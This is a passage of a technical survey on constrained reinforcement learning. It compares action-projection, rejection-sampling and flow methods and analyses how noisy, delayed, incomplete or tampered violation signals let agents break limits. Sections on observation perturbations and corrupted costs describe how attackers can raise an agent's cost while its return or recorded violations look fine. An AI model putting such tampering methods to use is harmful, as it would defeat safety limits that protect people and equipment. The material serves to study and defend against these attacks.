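| Truncated distribution | a convex set, for the sampling guarantee | feasible, in bounded time if the set is not too elongated | drawing samples; estimating the rescaling factor |
| ARAM | a feasibility test, plus a fallback | feasible once a draw passes; no limit on the number of draws | rejected draws; training for many reward weightings |
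| FlowPG | feasible samples and a solver | feasible through the final projection | generating samples; training the flow and running it in every update |
| CV-Flows | a differentiable formula for CV and a solver | feasible through the final projection | training the flow; parts of the feasible set may be missing |

ARAM is the only method in the table that can run on a yes/no test, if the designer supplies a fallback that needs no solver.

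The most obvious gap in the newer tests is the lack of ray maps. Neither the CV-Flows paper nor the ARAM paper includes α-projection with SAC. That method earned 9,646 on HalfCheetah in the 2023 benchmark, close to the best score, and its actions need no correction by a solver.

A fairer test would use the same learning algorithm for every method, tune each method separately and allow each the same total time, including any time spent training a flow or finding a centre. It would report the slowest times per action as well as the average, and the share of the feasible set that each policy can reach, because a policy with a low proposal violation rate can still have poor recall.

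## When the violation signal is wrong

Projection, rejection sampling and flows keep an agent within the limits set by its violation signal. If the signal is wrong, those limits differ from the real ones, and more training on the same signal won't correct the error. The harm depends on the kind of error and on how the learning method uses the signal.

### Six kinds of error

A violation signal can miss a violation by marking an infeasible action as feasible, or raise a false alarm by marking a feasible action as infeasible. Random noise causes both errors, and the error changes from one reading to the next. A delayed signal describes an earlier state or action. An incomplete signal omits part of the real constraint, so it can miss violations even when everything it measures is exact. Someone may also tamper with the observations or costs that reach the agent, choosing the errors that do the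 most harm.

| Error | Projection | Penalties | Rejection sampling | Flow training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | moves proposals to an edge outside the real limit | no penalty where the signal reads zero, whatever the weight | executes some infeasible draws | spreads actions over a partly infeasible area |
| False alarms | changes feasible proposals | drives the policy away from feasible actions | discards feasible draws and may never finish | leaves feasible actions uncovered |
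| Random noise | moves the edge with every reading | penalises feasible actions near the limit | lets an infeasible draw through sooner or later | blurs the edge of the learned set |
| Delay | uses the feasible set of an earlier state | blames the wrong action | uses the feasible set of an earlier state | covers the feasible set of an earlier state |
| Missing limit | can move proposals into the forbidden part | no penalty in the forbidden part | accepts draws from the forbidden part | covers the forbidden part |
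| Tampering | uses a feasible set that the attacker has shifted | leaves hidden violations unpunished | accepts actions that the attacker has disguised | learns a distorted set if the attacker can reach the training data |

### A biased signal on the disc

The allowed actions form the disc a1² + a2² ≤ 0.05. If the violation signal is 0.005 too low, every action with a1² + a2² ≤ 0.055 passes, which is an area 10% larger than the allowed disc. Rejection sampling from a uniform policy would then execute an infeasible action in 0.005/0.055, or about 9.1%, of steps.

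A projection that uses the same signal corrects none of these actions, because it changes only actions that the signal marks as infeasible. It moves those to the edge of the accepted area, where the sum of squares is 0.055, so every corrected action is still infeasible. For example, it moves the proposal (0.6, 0.3) to (0.210, 0.105). If an actor picked torques at random from the whole square, 96.1% of its executed actions would break the real limit, exactly as many as without projection, though most by only 0.005. A violation rate computed from the faulty signal would be zero.

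Neither penalties nor flows discourage violations that the signal misses. If a linear penalty is zero up to 0.055, an agent that gains from more torque stops there instead of at 0.05, and raising the penalty's weight doesn't help. In CV-Flows with λ = 1,000, the share of the target density outside the real disc rises from 2% to 10.7%.

A signal that is 0.005 too high accepts actions only up to 0.045. This removes 10% of the disc and lowers the strongest available torque by 5%, from 0.224 to 0.212, but every accepted action is feasible. The same error on both bounds of the ring is much worse. It lowers the outer limit and raises the inner limit to the same value, 0.045, which leaves a circle with no area, so rejection sampling would never accept a draw.

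A flow would work better on the ring because its target density falls off gradually on both sides of the circle. With λ = 1,000, 99.3% of that density still lies within the real limits. The final projection would then move harmless actions onto the circle, because the signal marks them as violations.

### Noise, delay and missing limits

Suppose the disc signal is right on average but has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. With uniform proposals, about 4% of the accepted actions are infeasible, and the test rejects about 4% of the feasible ones.

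Noise in the test is more dangerous when actions are drawn repeatedly. If a policy proposes only torques whose squares add up to 0.06, each proposal has a 2.3% chance of passing the noisy test. A sampler that keeps drawing will execute one of them after 44 tries on average. With an exact test, the sampler would reject them all and a fallback would take over.

Noise also biases the violation magnitude upward, because CV replaces negative readings with zero and keeps positive ones. An action exactly on the limit has a true CV of zero, but its average reading is 0.002. A penalty based on these readings discourages actions that are close to the limit but allowed.

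Delay matters most when the feasible set changes quickly. In the Hopper task that caps the sum of max(w_i a_i, 0) at 10, suppose two joints were turning at speed 8 when the sensor measured them. A torque of 0.625 on each joint would then bring the sum to exactly 10. If both joints have since sped up to 10, the same torques give 12.5, even though the projection was correct for the measured speeds. If a cost arrives three steps late, the learner stores it with the wrong action. A critic that sums future costs can still attribute some of that cost to the action that caused it, but only if the state contains information about the pending cost.

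The violation signal can miss a limit. Suppose the disc constraint protects the arm's motors from overheating, but its gearbox also requires a1 + a2 ≤ 0.25. About 5.6% of the disc violates this second limit, and an agent may choose actions there far more than 5.6% of the time if they earn more reward. Projection can also move an action into that region. The proposed action (0.2, 0.04) satisfies both limits, but (0.6, 0.6) projects to (0.158, 0.158), whose sum of 0.316 exceeds the gearbox limit.

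### Why a zero cost limit did not give zero violations

A cost signal can be accurate and still come too late to help, because in many navigation tasks it is zero for a near miss. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) trained agents on such tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, using CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. With a cost limit of 0.5, the average cost per episode settled around 0.5. With a limit of zero, agents trained with either algorithm still committed violations after training converged.

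They first tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but its return dropped sharply because it no longer optimized reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

They then changed the cost. One version added a cost for every step that brought the agent closer to the nearest hazard, equal to the distance it had moved. CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint but achieved a low return, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a satisfactory return. A version that also subtracted cost when the agent moved away failed with both algorithms. The negative costs could cancel the positive ones, so a total of zero no longer meant that the agent had stayed safe.

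AutoCost searches for an extra cost. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters that takes the robot's hazard sensor readings as input and outputs a nonnegative cost. The search starts with 50 random candidates, trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each, and keeps the 10% of candidates whose agents commit the fewest real violations. It then randomly changes these candidates and repeats the process.

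He and colleagues tested the winning cost with five seeds per environment. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both converged to zero violations in the environment used for the search and in three others with different tasks or obstacles. The extra cost lowered their returns. The cost also worked on a wheeled robot. On a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations while learning something useful, and CPO failed to learn the task with or without the extra cost.

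A map of the winning cost function shows that it penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard as well as in it. The combined cost never fell to its limit of zero during training, so the algorithms kept treating the policy as unsafe even after the real violations had stopped. This probably explains both the safety and the lower return. The method suits only simulation, since a single generation of the search needs 100 training runs, each with its own violations.

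### Cost critics that read too low

An agent can also misjudge its long-run cost even when the individual costs it receives are correct. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trace many violations during training to critics that underestimate future cost. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, the update favours actions with low estimated cost, which tend to be those whose cost the critic has underestimated.

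Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. The critic's later targets are computed from these low values, so the error accumulates. TD3 uses two critics to counter the opposite problem, overestimated reward.

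Gao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments, for both CPO and a PID Lagrangian method. If a critic's estimate is 20% too low and the budget is 25, a policy that seems to be exactly on budget has a true cost of about 31.

Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states from recent episodes and adds a cost to states that resemble them. For the current state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and computes

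extra cost = √( Σ ξ/(l_i² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

where l_i is the distance to the i-th of these states after compression to fewer dimensions. Before normalisation, the extra cost is 3.16 if all ten match the current state exactly, and 0.95 if each is 0.1 away. A factor β multiplies this cost, rising when the critic reads too low and falling when it reads too high.

They tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six seeds and 10 million steps per run. Their learning curves show fewer violations than the baselines, with similar or higher returns, and on the running tasks MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. Adding a fixed amount to the cost estimate worked less well. It lowered the return, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

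The proof that MICE's cost estimates converge to the true values assumes a table with finitely many states and an extra cost that shrinks to zero. The printed rule multiplies β by γⁿ at update n. With γ = 0.99, that factor is about 0.00004 by the thousandth update, so code that follows the formula literally would lose the correction early in training. Gao and colleagues also assume that the costs observed from the environment are free of noise. For noisy costs, they suggest storing a state only if its expected total cost is high, which reduces the effect of a single bad reading.

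### What can be guaranteed with noisy costs

If noise averages out, an agent can learn the true cost of an action by trying it often enough. The difficulty is staying safe until then. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, solve this for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the limit applies to the expected cost of an episode. Their algorithm adds an error margin to every cost estimate:

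pessimistic cost = average observed cost + (1 + HS)·√(Z/N)

H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, and N the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step. Z grows slowly with the size of the problem and the confidence required. The agent may use only policies whose pessimistic total cost is within the budget. With high probability, it then stays within the budget in every episode, and its regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy.

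This guarantee requires the agent to start with a policy known to be strictly under budget. The agent repeats that policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. Suppose there are ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and 100 million episodes, with a budget of 5 and a safe policy that costs 3. At 95% confidence, the agent would have to repeat the safe policy for at least 33 million episodes before trying anything else.

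Liu, Zhou and colleagues show that an agent can keep its total violation below a constant that doesn't grow with the number of episodes, even if it doesn't know a safe policy. It must still know that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the limit that policy stays. Individual episodes may still exceed the limit, because episodes under it offset episodes over it in the total.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, obtain the same zero-violation guarantee with smaller margins. In the example above, this would make the main term of the regret bound about ten times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their method still needs a safe starting policy, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment has no other way to be safe in the first episodes.

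Per-step limits are harder to guarantee, as Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, shows for a simpler problem without states. In each round, a learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, earns x, and sees a reading of how far x is above a limit. Consider two cases:

- The limit is always 0.5, and the sensor reads 0.1 too high or too low at random.
- The sensor is exact, and the limit jumps at random between 0.4 and 0.6.

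The readings are identical in both cases, so the learner has to behave the same way in both. If it always plays 0.5, it loses nothing in the first case, but in the second its excesses add up to about 50 over 1,000 rounds. If it always plays 0.4, it never breaks the limit but gives up 100 in reward in the first case. The best compromise, about 0.467, gives up about 33 in reward in the first case and exceeds the limit by a total of about 33 in the second. These losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so more learning doesn't help.

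Knowing that the noise follows a particular normal distribution improves this only slightly. But if savings in one round can offset excesses in another, an algorithm can make both the average loss and the average overspend shrink towards zero, even without a known safe action. Noisy readings are therefore a much smaller problem for a monthly energy budget than for a torque limit that must hold at every step. Aggarwal's result concerns limits that may change from round to round, so it doesn't contradict the guarantees for fixed costs.

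### Perturbed observations

An attacker who can alter sensor readings does not need to change the cost function. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained PPO-Lagrangian agents to run fast or to circle within boundaries. They then left the environment unchanged but altered each component of the observations by at most 0.05 for a car and 0.025 for a drone and the four-legged Ant.

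The most notable attack chooses the changes that increase the agent's reward. In these tasks, any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must break the constraint, so raising reward eventually raises cost too. On four of the six tasks, the agents' return rose under this attack while their cost went up by more than 70, so an operator who watched only the return would have seen an improvement.

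The defence was adversarial training, in which the agent practises with observations altered to cause the highest cost. The table shows returns without an attack and costs per episode with and without the reward-raising attack, averaged over five seeds of 50 episodes each.

| Task | Cost without attack | Cost under attack | Cost under attack after adversarial training | Return before adversarial training | Return after adversarial training |
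|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.02 | 561 | 506 |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 78.8 | 13.5 | 346 | 263 |
| Ant, running | 1.3 | 120.7 | 5.3 | 703 | 615 |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 89.2 | 9.0 | 447 | 270 |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 20.0 | 11.2 | 707 | 310 |
| Ant, circling | 4.5 | 80.6 | 9.0 | 187 | 122 |

The defence lowered the cost under attack on every task, but it also reduced the ordinary return by between 10% and 56%. Agents trained with random noise instead still had a cost of 184 under attack on the running task with the car, so passing a test with random sensor noise is weak evidence that an agent is safe against deliberate errors.

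Liu, Guo and colleagues also bound the extra cost of one altered observation. It is at most

2Lε( p·C + γC/(1 − γ) )

where ε is the size of the change, L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities shift with the observation, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step, and C is the largest cost per step. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1, γ = 0.99 and no unsafe state within one step, the bound is 9.9. Smoother policies and more distance from danger both lower it.

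Keeping the cost function secret may not protect an agent. In an experiment from *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker inferred the constraint from recordings of safe behaviour, without using the true costs. On all four tasks, the average cost per episode rose from less than 1 to between 69 and 267. The attacker had access to the trained policy's internals and changed the observations by up to 0.10, at least twice as much as in the earlier study.

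*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks whose changes build on each other over time. Its defence trains a critic to estimate the highest cost that any permitted change could cause, then requires that estimate to stay within the limit. The paper reports costs up to 191 times lower under attack and returns up to 1.34 times higher. However, the printed training target for the critic takes the lowest cost over the possible actions, while the definition takes the highest. A critic trained on the printed target would learn the cost of the mildest attack.

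Projection can still allow a violation if an attacker falsifies its input. Suppose a ball is at 0.98, the wall is at 1.0, and an attacker makes the position read 0.93. Even a projection with a perfect formula would allow a movement of 0.07, which would take the ball past the wall to 1.05.

### Corrupted costs

Besides observations, an attacker can alter the rewards or costs that the agent learns from, its actions before they take effect, or how the environment responds. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists all three among the known attacks on reinforcement learning. Altered actions are a particular problem for projection because the attacker can change an action after projection has corrected it.

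*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) models corrupted rewards with an attacker who has a fixed probability of replacing each reward. An attacker could corrupt costs in the same way. If 10% of all costs are hidden at random, an agent with a budget of 25 will settle at a real cost of about 27.8. Hiding costs selectively does more damage. If a robot can take a shortcut through either of two hazards and the attacker erases every cost from one of them, the robot can learn to use that hazard every time and record no violations.

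False costs can make an agent too cautious. A single false cost of 1,000 in 100 episodes raises the average by 10, which could make an already cautious agent stop working. With a budget of zero, every false cost raises a Lagrangian multiplier for the rest of training, which makes the agent more cautious. Projection with a known formula doesn't learn from costs, so attacks on the cost signal don't change its limits.

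### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is a safety margin. If the disc signal can be wrong by at most 0.005, the designer can tighten the limit by that amount. Even when the signal is right, the tighter limit rules out as many feasible actions as a signal that reads 0.005 too high would. He and colleagues compared hand-set margins around hazards with the cost that AutoCost had found. Tripling the margin also gave zero violations, but the return was much lower. Setting margins by hand also requires knowing the size of each hazard and the robot's distance from it.

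An ensemble replaces one cost model with several and uses the highest prediction. Suppose five models of the disc constraint have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.005. An action that exceeds the limit by 0.005 passes one model 16% of the time, but passes all five only 0.01% of the time. But the ensemble also rejects an action that is 0.005 within the limit 58% of the time, compared with 16% for one model.

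The models' errors are rarely independent, because the models usually learn from the same data. If all five estimates are 0.005 too low for the same reason, the five models together detect no more violations than one would. Gao and colleagues used the larger of two cost estimates on two navigation tasks. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, which they attribute to errors the two critics still shared.

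A calibrated error bound sets the margin from measured errors. One method, split conformal prediction, compares the model's predictions with the true values for a fresh set of actions. With 99 actions, the designer subtracts each prediction from its true value and adds the 95th smallest difference to all later predictions. For a new action from the same source, the corrected prediction is then too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

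A policy in training is not the same source, however, because its actions change and training for reward favours actions whose cost the model underestimates. The designer therefore has to repeat the calibration with the current policy. A 5% error rate may also be far too high for a limit that applies at every step. Lowering it requires more measurements and a wider margin, which excludes more of the actions that earn reward.

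Margins, ensembles and calibration work on the signal before the agent acts. An independent check tests the action that is about to reach the motors, after projection and any point where an attacker could change it. The check must not share the first signal's formula, sensors or training data. If the first test lets through 9.1% infeasible actions and the second misses one in ten of those, about 0.9% remain, whereas a second copy of the first test would leave all 9.1%.

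The check also needs a safe action to fall back on. Zero torque is allowed on the disc but lies in the hole of the ring, so the ring needs a fallback such as (0.21, 0). Each false alarm replaces a useful action with this fallback, and the check adds computing time to every step. A separate measurement afterwards, such as the actual motor current, can reveal violations that both tests missed, but too late to prevent them.
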